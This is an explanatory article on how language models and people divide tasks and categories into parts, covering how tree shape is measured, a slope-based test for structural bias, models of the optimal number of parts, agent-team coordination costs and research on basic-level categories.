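# Structural biases in how language models divide tasks and goals into parts

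## What a decomposition is and how its shape is measured

A decomposition is a division of a task, a goal or a subject into parts. The decomposer (the person, model or fixed procedure that chooses the parts) often divides them again, so the result is a tree. The wording of a task seldom determines how many parts to make, how often to divide them again, how small the last pieces should be or how general each part's name should be, so the decomposer has to decide. Psychologists have studied for half a century how people make these decisions, and language models now make them too. A model has a structural bias if it tends to produce a certain shape of decomposition even when the structure of the task calls for another.

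A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, a document or a set of instructions, it produces a reply. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as searching the web or changing a file. The software adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again until the work is complete. On long tasks the accumulated text becomes unwieldy, so people often have a model split the task into parts first.

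*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a plan-and-execute pattern in which a planner breaks the task into subtasks and one or more executors carry them out. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support a version that keeps splitting the task during the work. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a main agent in these tools delegates pieces to sub-agents, each with its own instructions, a restricted set of tools and a separate context that leaves out the rest of the job. Systems that write literature surveys usually draft an outline first. Evaluators grade long reports against checklists, which divide "a good report" into items that can be checked one at a time, and a model can write the checklist too. Factored cognition, which aims to solve a hard problem through many small and mostly independent subproblems, depends more heavily on the division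 than any of these.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework* notes that dividing a task into too many subtasks creates needless coordination, while dividing it into too few leaves each subtask too complex for its executor.

### Two ways to organise a conference

Suppose a conference organiser writes a flat list of twelve jobs: invite speakers, arrange their travel, issue a call for papers, review the submissions, book a hall, hire projectors, choose a caterer, collect dietary requirements, open registration, print badges, build a website, and send out announcements. A colleague starts with three parts (programme, venue, participants), splits each in two (speakers and papers, rooms and food, registration and publicity), then splits each of those in two again and arrives at the same twelve jobs.

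Both divisions are trees. The whole task is the root, every item is a node, and a leaf is a part the decomposer does not divide further. The branching factor of a node is the number of parts directly beneath it. Depth is the number of levels of division between the whole and its leaves. The flat list has a branching factor of 12 and a depth of 1. The layered plan has a branching factor of 3 at the root and 2 at every other node that is divided, and a depth of 3.

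Granularity is how small the leaves are relative to the whole task. It is the same for both plans, since each leaf is a twelfth of the work if the jobs are equal in size. If the colleague had stopped one level earlier, that plan would have had six leaves, each twice as large.

The names of the parts can vary in how specific they are, even when the structure stays the same. "Book a room", "book a lecture hall" and "book a tiered lecture hall" can describe the same job at three levels of category, just as "animal", "dog" and "beagle" can describe the same creature. Detecting this difference requires reading the names, not just counting nodes. The difference matters because people most readily name things at a middle level, called the basic level.

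Researchers count depth in different ways. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared category trees built by models with the expert trees in 72 published surveys of language-model research. It counts levels of category including the root, so its figures are one higher than the number of levels of division. *LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared plans for the legal work of setting up a small business. It reports a depth of 1.0 for model plans that have ten subtasks with an average of 3.8 further nodes under each. Such a plan has two levels of division if counted from the whole task, so the published figure apparently starts from the subtask. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses "depth" to mean the number of stages in a pipeline that run one after another.

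That last usage points to another structure that plans have besides the tree. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the planner produces a directed acyclic graph, a network of subtasks in which arrows mark dependencies and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Nobody can print badges before people have registered, so an arrow runs from registration to badges. The arrow shows order and does not make badges a part of registration, so twelve jobs in strict sequence still form a tree of depth 1.

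### Parts and kinds

Dividing a task, as the layered conference plan does, produces a partonomy, a hierarchy in which each lower item is a part of the one above it. When a survey divides a subject, the result is a taxonomy, in which each lower item is a kind of the one above it. Trade fairs and academic conferences, for example, are kinds of event.

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, use cars to contrast kinds with parts. Sedans and station wagons are kinds of car, while engines, wheels and doors are parts of one. Both relations are transitive, so both produce hierarchies, and the two trees look alike when drawn. But properties generally pass down a taxonomy and not a partonomy, so if cars run on land, we can infer that sedans do, but not that car doors do.

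Confusing parts with kinds causes practical problems when dividing tasks. An organiser normally has to complete all the parts of a job but may need only one of several kinds. If a plan divides "raise money" into selling tickets, finding sponsors and applying for a grant, it is unclear whether the organiser must do all three or can choose among them. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, found the two relations hardest to tell apart in activities and abstract nouns. For example, "frying is part of cooking" and "frying is a type of cooking" are both acceptable English. Tversky and Hemenway recognised parts by whether they fit a "has a" sentence, which works for objects (a dog has a leg) but fails for activities, since nobody would say that shopping has paying, although paying is part of shopping. In the execution traces in *LawFlow*, the models often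 worked through every branch of a plan where the situation called for choosing one, which is the kind of fault one would expect from confusing parts with kinds.

Winston and colleagues distinguish six relations that English speakers express with "part of", including component and object (pedal and bike), member and collection (ship and fleet), and feature and activity (paying and shopping). When a chain of "part of" statements mixes these relations, the conclusion does not follow. For example, Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department. Likewise, if the meaning of "part" changes between levels of a plan, the leaves may not be parts of the original task.

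Zacks and Tversky (2001) point out in *Event structure in perception and conception* that events and activities belong to hierarchies of kinds and hierarchies of parts. A workshop, for example, is a kind of meeting and can also be part of a conference. A finding about one sort of hierarchy may not hold for the other. A model that draws shallow category trees might write deep plans, so the two need to be measured separately. Leaf size is an amount of work in a task tree but a number of items in a category tree. In the expert category trees that Zhang and colleagues collected, an average survey files 53 papers under 14 leaf categories, or a little under four papers per leaf.

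### How branching and depth fix the size of the leaves

If every node divides into b parts and every branch runs to depth d, the tree has b^d leaves. Dividing a task of W units evenly among them gives each leaf W / b^d units.

Suppose a decomposer splits 400 hours of work into five equal parts and each part into five more. With branching factor b = 5 and depth d = 2, this gives 25 leaves of 16 hours each. A third level gives 125 leaves of 3.2 hours, and a fourth allows up to 625 leaves, enough to reach single hours. Dividing W hours of work into leaves of size s takes a depth of log(W/s) / log b, rounded up. For one-hour leaves, the formula gives 3.7, which rounds up to 4. Wider branching makes the tree shallower, so reaching one-hour leaves takes two levels with b = 20 but nine with b = 2.

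A fixed shape matters because the pieces grow with the task. If the same decomposer is given 4,000 hours of work and again makes five parts of five, each leaf holds 160 hours. The plan has the same number of lines and looks as orderly as before, but the pieces are ten times as large. Going deeper gives the decomposer more chances to go wrong, since a full tree with b = 5 takes 6 divisions to reach depth 2 and 156 to reach depth 4.

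The formula applies only to full trees, and real trees are lopsided. The expert taxonomies in *TaxoBench* have a mean branching factor of 2.52 and a mean depth of 4.86 category levels, or 3.86 divisions. A full tree with those dimensions would have about 35 leaves, but the experts drew 14. Many branches stop early, so the average paper sits beneath only 4.46 category levels. Researchers should therefore count leaves where possible instead of estimating them from averages.

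### A test for structural bias

A single task cannot reveal a structural bias. A model that divides the conference into seven parts may have found seven parts in it, or it may divide everything into seven. The test needs tasks of many sizes and, for each one, a reference decomposition, meaning a division by experts or by an exact planner (a program that computes a correct plan) against which to compare the model's. Plot the logarithm of the model's number of parts, m, against the logarithm of the reference number, r, and fit a straight line:

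log m = a + β log r

The slope β measures how the model's count changes with the reference count. Each doubling of the reference count multiplies the model's count by 2^β, or about 1.4 when β = 0.5. The model's count grows in proportion to the reference count when β = 1 and stays fixed when β = 0. Some invented figures show the main patterns.

| | r = 4 | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 256 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
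| Follows the task | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1 |
| Follows the task, cuts twice as fine | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1 |
| Follows the task weakly | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Fixed count | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The second row shows that a model with a slope of 1 can still be biased. This model consistently produces small pieces, and that bias appears in the intercept a. The test works equally well for the number of leaves or the number of parts directly under the root, provided that the model and the reference are counted in the same way. Depth needs no logarithm because, at a given branching factor, it already grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves.

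Average counts cannot substitute for the slope. In *TaxoBench*, Gemini-3-Pro produced an average of 13.8 leaf categories per survey and the experts 14.0, but the expert number varies a good deal from survey to survey, and a model that made fourteen categories for every survey would have matched the average just as well. Chen and colleagues asked a model to decompose arithmetic expressions of the form (a op b) op (c op d), where "op" stands for an operation such as addition, and scored the result for "granularity error" and wasted subtasks. Every such expression takes exactly three operations, so the reference is beyond dispute, and the experiment can show whether a model makes too many or too few steps at that size. It cannot yield a slope, because the reference count never varies.

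Outside arithmetic, the reference may be only one of several valid divisions. *LawFlow* records law students taking different, equally legitimate routes through tasks of similar complexity, and *TaxoBench* has a single expert tree for each survey, though others might have been valid. Zhang and colleagues had two people build new trees for ten of the surveys. The two people's trees scored only 50.56% against each other on a measure of how similar the chains of categories above each paper are, where identical trees score 100%. Yet their trees had nearly the same depth, averaging 4.60 and 4.70 levels, compared with 4.70 for the published ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that shape is a more stable reference than content.

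The prompt can also set the number of parts. A request for "five key steps" will produce a slope of 0, however many steps the model would otherwise choose. An example plan with four items, a form with a fixed number of fields or a length limit may have the same effect less obviously. When Zhang and colleagues put an explicit depth target in the prompt, three of four models complied, and GPT-5 reached the expert average of 4.86 levels. The shallower trees it had built before were therefore a default under one set of instructions. A fair test leaves the number of parts open and repeats the request in several wordings to see whether the slope changes.

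Noise alone will flatten the line. Suppose a model follows the task perfectly, but the reference counts are somewhat arbitrary because one expert lists eight jobs where another would list twelve. Random errors in the model's counts merely scatter the points up and down, and the fitted slope stays correct on average. Errors in the reference counts spread the points sideways and pull the slope toward 0. If those errors are independent of the true counts and of the model's answers, the expected slope is

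β × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log counts across the tasks and E is the variance of the errors in the reference, also in logs. Let both be 0.25 in natural logarithms, which means that a typical task lies within a factor of about 1.6 of the middle and a typical expert is off by as much. A true slope of 1 then appears as 0.5, and the model looks like the one in the third row of the table.

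Choosing tasks from a wider range of sizes helps most. If a typical task lies within a factor of 4.5 of the middle, V rises to 2.25 and the same model shows a slope of 0.9. Averaging the log counts of four independent experts cuts E to a quarter and brings the slope to 0.8 even with the narrow range. Deming regression allows for errors on both axes, but it requires the ratio of the two error variances, which a researcher can estimate only from repeated references and repeated runs of the model. The errors would need nineteen times the variance of the true counts to bring a true slope of 1 down to 0.05. A slope near 0 across tasks of very different sizes is therefore hard to attribute to errors in the reference, but a slope of 0.5 over a narrow range is weak evidence about the model because those errors could produce it.

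## How many parts a task should be divided into

Comparing a model's division of a task with an expert's shows whether they differ, but not which is better. Judging that requires stating what the division is for, usually a correct result with an acceptable use of resources, and working out how many parts serve that purpose best.

### Smaller parts and more joins

Smaller parts are easier to get right, but each added part creates another place where one piece of work has to fit another, and mistakes happen there too. For example, the person who books a conference hall may assume 200 guests while the person who opens registration allows 300.

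An invented formula shows how the two effects trade off. Let L be the size of a task and n the number of equal parts, and let the chance of completing the whole task correctly be

exp(−n[c(L/n)² + h])

Here c(L/n)² is the risk inside one part. It grows with the square of the part's size, so a part twice as long is four times as risky. The risk at each join, h, is the same whatever the size of the parts. Multiplying out gives a total risk of cL²/n + hn, in which the first term falls as n rises and the second grows. The total is lowest where its derivative, −cL²/n² + h, equals zero, which gives

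n* = L√(c/h)

With c = h = 0.01, the best number of parts is L. The table compares this choice with two planners that each use a fixed number of parts.

| Task size L | Always 5 parts | Always 40 parts | Best number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On the smallest task, the planner that always makes five parts does almost as well as possible, so an observer would not suspect a fault. On a task four times as large, it nearly always fails, while the best division still succeeds almost half the time. In general, missing the best count by a factor of x in either direction multiplies the total risk by (x + 1/x)/2. An error of a factor of two adds only 25% to the risk, but an error of a factor of eight quadruples it. A fixed count therefore does the most damage when tasks vary widely in size.

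The square in the formula is arbitrary, but the main result does not depend on it. If r(s) is the risk inside a part of size s, the total risk is L × (r(s) + h)/s. Since L only scales this total, the best part size is the same for every task, and the best number of parts grows in proportion to L.

This conclusion holds only if the risk inside a part grows faster than the part's size and the number of joins grows in proportion to the number of parts. If risk grows only in proportion to size, dividing the task doesn't reduce the total risk inside the parts, and each join adds more. If every part must fit every other, there are about n²/2 joins, and the best number of parts is about (cL²/h)^(1/3), which grows as L^(2/3). A task eight times as large then needs only four times as many parts. A model whose part counts grow more slowly than its tasks may therefore be right if the work is tightly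 connected. The formula also leaves out anything the decomposer forgets to include, and these omissions can accumulate over several levels of division.

### Options per step and number of steps

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a standard for chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. They treat answering a question as classification, in which the model picks one of N possible answers. Their starting point is a power law for the error of a classifier with m classes:

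error ∝ m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

D is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways inputs vary. The number of classes, m, has two effects. Dividing D examples among more classes leaves fewer for each, so the distance from a new input to the nearest example of its own class grows by a factor of m^(1/d). More classes in the same space are also closer together, so the classifier's output has to change more sharply from one point to the next, which contributes another factor of m^(1/d).

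The derivation sets only a lower limit on that sharpness, and Nadgir and colleagues assume that the actual sharpness grows at the same rate as the limit. They tested the law by training an image classifier on the same photographs sorted into different numbers of classes. The error rose roughly as m^0.31 when each class held similar things. It stayed roughly constant when the classes were random mixtures, which violate the assumption that a class occupies one continuous region.

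Now let the model make n choices in a row, each among m options, instead of one choice among all N. Reaching every answer requires m^n = N, so n = ln N / ln m. Adding the errors of the separate choices gives a total proportional to

(ln N / ln m) × m^(2/d)

Nadgir and colleagues show that an equal number of options at every step gives the lowest total. The size of the task appears only in the factor ln N, which has no influence on the best value of m. Minimising over m gives

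m* = e^(d/2) and n* = (2/d) ln N

The optimal number of options, called the degree, therefore doesn't depend on task size, while the optimal depth grows with the logarithm of task size. This means the same degree can suit tasks of different sizes, even though they need different depths.

With d = 3, for example, the best degree is about 4.5 for any task, while the best depth is 4.6 for a thousand possible answers and 9.2 for a million (real trees would have to round these). A tree with its depth fixed at 2 needs about 32 options per step for a thousand answers, and its error is 1.6 times the minimum. For a million answers, it needs 1,000 options per step, and its error rises to 8 times the minimum.

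This result applies more directly to category trees than to plans. The branches in this tree are alternatives, and the model follows a single path through them, just as a reader looking for a paper chooses one branch at each level of a category tree. Someone carrying out a plan has to complete all its leaves, so the result doesn't imply that every heading in a plan should have four or five subtasks. In a plan, a chain of n reasoning steps corresponds to a flat list of n parts. For such chains, the theory agrees with the invented formula above. An answer that consists of L yes-or-no decisions has 2^L possible values, so (2/d) ln N is proportional to L.

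The experimental support is strongest for small models. Nadgir and colleagues trained two-layer networks on artificial logic puzzles and found that chains longer than necessary did harm when each step had few options but helped, up to a point, when each step had many. When they varied the length of reasoning in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics problems, the error was usually lowest at an intermediate length. They divided competition problems into four difficulty groups, using the cutoffs that gave the clearest signal, and the hardest group showed no clear optimum. The prompts that produced the longest answers included an instruction to recheck each step, so they changed the kind of work as well as the number of steps. Nadgir and colleagues regard these results as consistent with an optimal length, not as proof of one.

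Their theory also implies that a more capable model needs fewer steps, because it captures more of the dimensions along which inputs vary. The best division therefore depends on which model carries it out, and a reference decomposition that suits one model may be too fine for its successor. The theory does not extend to creative writing and other open-ended work, which has no limited set of correct answers to choose from.

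### Dividing down to single moves

If joining the parts takes almost no effort, the best plan is to divide the task as finely as possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Models that try to write out the whole sequence usually fail beyond five or six disks.

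Their system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. The prompt contains the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats each call until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), since both are signs of confusion. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

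Meyerson and colleagues also calculated how cost rises when each call covers more moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p and each call covers m moves, the expected cost of a task of s moves grows roughly as p^(−m) × s ln s. Cost grows exponentially with m because voting works only if whole sequences match, and long sequences seldom do. At p = 0.99, a task costs about 2.7 times as much with 100-move calls as with one-move calls, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000-move calls, less a small saving from needing fewer votes.

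Meyerson and colleagues, rather than the model, chose this division. They assumed the definition of a step in advance and wrote the strategy into every prompt, because they wanted to study execution separately from planning. Their result is therefore evidence that a model can carry out very small parts reliably, but not evidence about whether it would divide a task that way. Their cost formula also has no fixed charge per call, so the smallest parts always come out cheapest. Omitting that charge is reasonable for the Towers of Hanoi, where a short list of disk positions gives the next call everything it needs, but few tasks can be handed over so simply. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they did let models choose the subtasks, with one group of agents proposing divisions and another voting on them. They describe the results as promising, but they had fixed the number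 of parts in each division at two.

Dividing a task into single moves can fail when the model is unreliable on a few of them. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this division on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. They also supplied the strategy and had the model make one move per call. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, error rates on the Towers of Hanoi stayed at or below 8% per move up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were nearly free of errors, but from n = 12 onwards the model got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct those moves because the majority is wrong, and later calls can't notice the mistake because they have no record of earlier moves.

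Under Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, the system still commits to one move at a time. When several answers disagree, however, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote among the overlapping predictions. With 12 pieces a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate to 56%, from 16% with voting on single moves. With 13 pieces, where single-move voting failed, it reached 76%. But Qwen3-235B did better with single-move voting at 14 pieces (100% versus 84%), and the hard moves differed between models. Both findings suggest that the best amount of work per call varies within a task and between models, so even an ideal decomposer might not make equal parts.

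### Grain in instructions

*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that success was lowest at a medium level of detail, whereas in the invented formula it has a single peak and falls off on both sides. The benchmark has 20 household tasks in a simulated grid world, each with instructions at several levels of detail, from single actions to general goals such as cleaning the shoes. The researchers trained agents to choose actions from an image and an instruction. Agents trained and tested on fine instructions did well, those on medium instructions did worst, and those on coarse instructions fell in between.

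Coarse instructions are easier to guess from the picture, so an agent can learn to ignore them. The recovery therefore seems to have little to do with the merits of coarse division. When Huang and colleagues removed the instructions, success fell by 36.3 points for agents trained on fine ones and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. Given only the goal, the coarse-trained agents succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% with no language. An evaluator who looked only at success rates might conclude that coarse parts work well, even though the agent hardly uses them.

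Huang and colleagues also argue against using depth to compare how finely different tasks are divided, because the number of levels available depends on the task. Some tasks have interleaved goals that don't fit a clean hierarchy. In the Sussman anomaly, a block-stacking problem, completing either of two goals first means undoing it to reach the other. Other tasks are easy to split into superficial substeps. The same level can therefore be a single action in one plan and a morning's work in another.

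They instead use width, the largest number of facts an agent has to track at once while following an instruction. To clean the second of two shoes, for example, the agent has to keep hold of the rag, keep it wet, leave the first shoe clean and approach the second, so the width is four. Success was lower at greater widths, whether an episode needed few instructions or many. Counts of words, objects and verbs were not consistently related to success.

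Computing width requires a symbolic description of the task and an optimal plan, and nobody has these for a task like organising a conference. When width can't be computed, evaluators have to compare how deeply a model divides each task with a reference for that task, as in the test for structural bias.

### The price of extra parts

Dividing a task also costs money because it uses more tokens. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of using GPT-4o-mini, from answering directly to writing an explicit plan and making separate calls to carry out its subtasks. On grade-school mathematics, chain of thought within a single call scored 93.5%, and a plan whose subtasks formed a dependency graph scored 90.8%. On a creative writing task in which the story has to include the answers to five trivia questions, the graph scored higher, at 64.3% compared with 49.6% for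 chain of thought. On the writing task, a plan carried out in sequence used ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most, and the graph generally used about four times as many.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose choosing a method for each task, checking the answer, and moving to a more elaborate method only if the check shows low confidence. They report that no method they tested was both cheaper and more accurate than this. The methods differ in more than the number of parts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that number. It does show that always preferring explicit plans would waste money on some tasks and be worth the cost on others.

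They also separated the model that writes the plan from the model that carries it out, using three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems. A larger executor improved accuracy much more than a larger planner. If that holds elsewhere, a capable executor may compensate for a poor division of the task, and final accuracy will be a weak test of the planner.

The joins between parts are easiest to observe when several agents share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. The study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation across six benchmarks. It is often known by the number 180, which counts the combinations on only four of those benchmarks.

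On financial analysis, teams led by a coordinating agent raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. A single agent had to search news and company filings one after another, while a team could search them in parallel. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Making a diorite wall takes three actions: look up the recipe, place the blocks, and craft. The coordinated team needed only the agent that did the crafting, but it also assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

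These unnecessary jobs used up budget that the crafting needed. By Kim and colleagues' measure, coordination added 58% to the single agent's workload when team members worked independently, and 515% when they reported to a coordinator and also exchanged messages with each other. The experiment varied how the agents were organised and not the number of parts directly, so it is better evidence about the overhead of joining parts than about how many parts to use. Still, PlanCraft is a clear case of a system dividing a task that should have stayed whole. Kim and colleagues' statistical model used measured features of the task and the team to pick the best organisation for 87% of held-out configurations, although it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

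### Cutting where connections are weak

PlanCraft tasks are short but tightly connected, and two tasks of the same size can differ greatly in how connected they are. In *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use these connections to decide how to divide a task. Their method, ACONIC, treats a task as a set of variables and constraints. Scheduling two meetings, for instance, means choosing times and rooms (the variables) so that nobody is in two places at once (a constraint). Connecting every two variables that share a constraint produces a graph.

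ACONIC then sorts the variables into overlapping groups, arranged as a tree. Each constraint must fit inside at least one group, and the groups containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. These rules ensure that local solutions that agree on their shared variables combine into a solution of the whole. The best division makes the largest group as small as possible, and the size of that group minus one is the graph's treewidth. A hundred variables that each constrain only the next in line divide into 99 pairs, but if they all constrain one another, they cannot be divided at all. The number of variables alone therefore cannot determine the right number of parts.

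Zhou and colleagues tested ACONIC on logic puzzles written as stories. In the baseline, the model saw all of the puzzle's conditions at every round, while with ACONIC it saw only those in the group it was working on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate rose from 49.3% to 58.1% and Llama-3-70B's from 21.5% to 36.5%, though part of this gain may come simply from reading less at a time. On questions about databases, accuracy was 56.1% with ACONIC and 50.7% with Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning.

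As Zhou and colleagues point out, ordinary software can already solve these puzzles. Many practical tasks are also too vague to write down fully as constraints. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same university, extracts the constraints automatically. A cheap model lists each problem's variables and constraints, and the method uses the resulting graph to predict whether another model will answer correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.727 at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, compared with 0.691 for the best earlier method. Constraint structure therefore gives some information about difficulty that other methods miss, but the improvement is small.

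People also seem to divide tasks at well-connected places. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the resulting plan much worse. Someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might first head for a café they know, because both halves of the route are then easier to work out. If there are three choices at each of ten turns, a full search covers 59,049 routes. If the walker knows a place they will pass after five turns, they can search each half separately, which covers 243 routes per half.

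Their model adds the length of a route to the time a search procedure takes to find it, and averages this sum over all the journeys a person might make. The value of a set of subgoals is the negative of that average, so the best subgoals depend on the search procedure. A halfway point helps a systematic search but slows a random walk, because the walk would often have reached the goal without passing through that point.

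Correa and colleagues computed the predictions of this and rival theories for 11,117 maps, covering every possible way of connecting eight locations into a single network. They then tested 806 people on 30 of the maps. Participants learned a map by travelling around it, with the locations arranged in a circle so that distances on the screen did not indicate which locations were connected. Afterwards they named the locations they would use as subgoals.

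Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose, planning cost fitted these choices best, provided the search tried short routes before longer ones. A simple rule of thumb, betweenness centrality, fitted even better. It scores each location by how often the shortest routes between other locations pass through that location. Its predictions closely matched those of the planning-cost theory across the 11,117 maps, so people may be using something like it as a shortcut.

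Participants named one location per question, and the planning-cost predictions covered one subgoal at a time. The experiment therefore supports planning cost as an explanation of where people divide a task, but it did not measure how many parts they would divide it into. A map of eight locations also gives people little opportunity to divide subgoals further.

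## The level at which people name and divide things

A decomposer has to name the parts of a task as well as choose them, and the effort of planning does not determine how specific those names should be. Studies of how people classify plants, animals and household objects suggest that people default to a middle level of specificity, called the basic level, and have the most to say about things at that level.

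### Ranks in folk classification

The idea comes partly from anthropology. Brent Berlin and his colleagues studied how traditional societies, especially the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, classify living things, and found the same few ranks in many languages. The top rank is the kingdom, such as plant, which many languages don't name. The ranks below it are life forms (tree, vine), generics (oak, maple), specifics (white oak) and occasionally varietals (swamp white oak).

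The generic rank is the core of folk classifications. Berlin argued that generic names are the first plant names to appear in a language. Tversky and Hemenway note that this rank also has the richest set of distinctions, and that the other ranks develop later and are optional. A folk classification therefore grows outward from the middle, whereas a decomposer that starts with the whole task works from the top down.

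The resulting hierarchy is shallow and wide. A language typically has a handful of life forms but may have several hundred generics, most with no named kinds beneath them. If 400 generics fell under 5 life forms, the average life form would have 80 branches, whereas the expert trees in *TaxoBench* average about 2.5 branches per node. Having 80 branches causes little trouble for someone who sees an oak, because they can recognise it without first working down from "plant", but it would burden a reader searching a survey from the top.

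### Three levels of furniture

Ethnobiologists such as Berlin identified ranks mainly by linguistic criteria. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, looked for psychological evidence and extended the question to manufactured objects. They chose nine hierarchies with three levels each, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and called the levels superordinate, basic and subordinate. They hypothesized that the basic level is the most general one at which members of a category have a lot in common.

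In the first of twelve experiments, 200 students had 90 seconds per word to list attributes of the thing it named. Twenty students saw each word, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists so that, for example, any attribute of all chairs also counted for kitchen chairs. The table shows the average number of attributes per category after these corrections.

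| Hierarchy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (chair, kitchen chair) | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool (saw, hack saw) | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle (bus, city bus) | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Average of all six non-biological hierarchies | 1.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Tree (oak, white oak) | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish (trout, rainbow trout) | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird (sparrow, song sparrow) | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

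The corrected list of attributes for furniture was empty. The list for chairs included legs, a seat, a back and several others, and the list for kitchen chairs added nothing. In the six non-biological hierarchies, moving from the top level to the middle added about seven attributes on average, and moving from the middle to the bottom added fewer than two. Vehicles were an exception, with another five added at the bottom. To check that the lists described objects and not just words, two people wrote down the attributes of 20 actual examples of each of nine basic categories. Their lists included every attribute on the corrected lists.

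In the second experiment, students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. Rosch and colleagues counted a movement only if at least four people described the same motion of the same body part at the same point in the sequence. Bending the knees to sit down counted as a different movement from bending them to put one's feet on a desk. The six non-biological superordinates had fewer than two shared movements on average, while the basic and subordinate categories both had between 17 and 18. For example, people sit on every sort of chair in much the same way but use other kinds of furniture differently.

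Shapes followed the same pattern. Rosch and colleagues traced photographs, scaled the outlines to the same size and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, members of a basic category overlapped more with one another than with other members of the same superordinate. Students also looked at outlines made by averaging two objects. When both objects came from the same basic category, students named the category correctly for an average of 25 of 32 drawings. When the objects came from different basic categories, such as a shirt and a shoe, students who recognised neither object did no better than chance at identifying the drawing as clothing.

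The later experiments tested how people use categories. Students took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture matched a basic-level name such as "chair", compared with 591 for a superordinate name such as "furniture" and 659 for a subordinate name such as "living room chair". Three-year-olds picked the two pictures that belonged together 99% of the time when the match was at the basic level, such as two cats, but only 55% of the time when it was at the superordinate level. American Sign Language had a settled sign for 90% of the non-biological basic categories in the study, compared with 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates.

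The naming experiment bears most directly on structural bias. Students wrote names under pictures in packets of three kinds. In the first kind, a superordinate name such as "furniture" was enough to distinguish each picture from the rest. The second required basic names, and the third required subordinate names because it contained pairs such as a kitchen chair and a living room chair. About 99% of the names students wrote were basic, whichever kind of packet they had, even though other students knew most of the alternatives when tested. The students weren't simply choosing the most common word, because in nine of the fifteen comparisons for which Rosch and colleagues had word counts, the superordinate name was more frequent in written English than the basic one.

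The students only had to name each object, so they had little reason to make the names distinctive. The result shows that they had a strong default to the basic level when the prompt left the level open, as most requests to divide a task do. People might not stick to that level if it caused confusion.

### Why the middle level wins

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. Wings are a good cue for birds because most things with wings are birds. To score a whole category, they added up the cue validities of its attributes. Superordinate categories score lower than basic ones because their members share few attributes. Subordinate categories also score lower because they share most of their attributes with neighbouring categories. For example, legs and a seat are poor cues for kitchen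 chairs because other chairs have them too.

The problem with cue validity, as the psychologist Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982, is that for any given feature it is always highest at the top of the hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The reverse measure, the probability that a member of the category has the feature, is generally highest at the bottom. A larger proportion of robins than of birds can fly, for example. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) discusses an earlier proposal by Jones to multiply the two probabilities. The product can be highest at a middle level, but Corter and Gluck saw no clear reason to multiply the probabilities rather than combine them another way.

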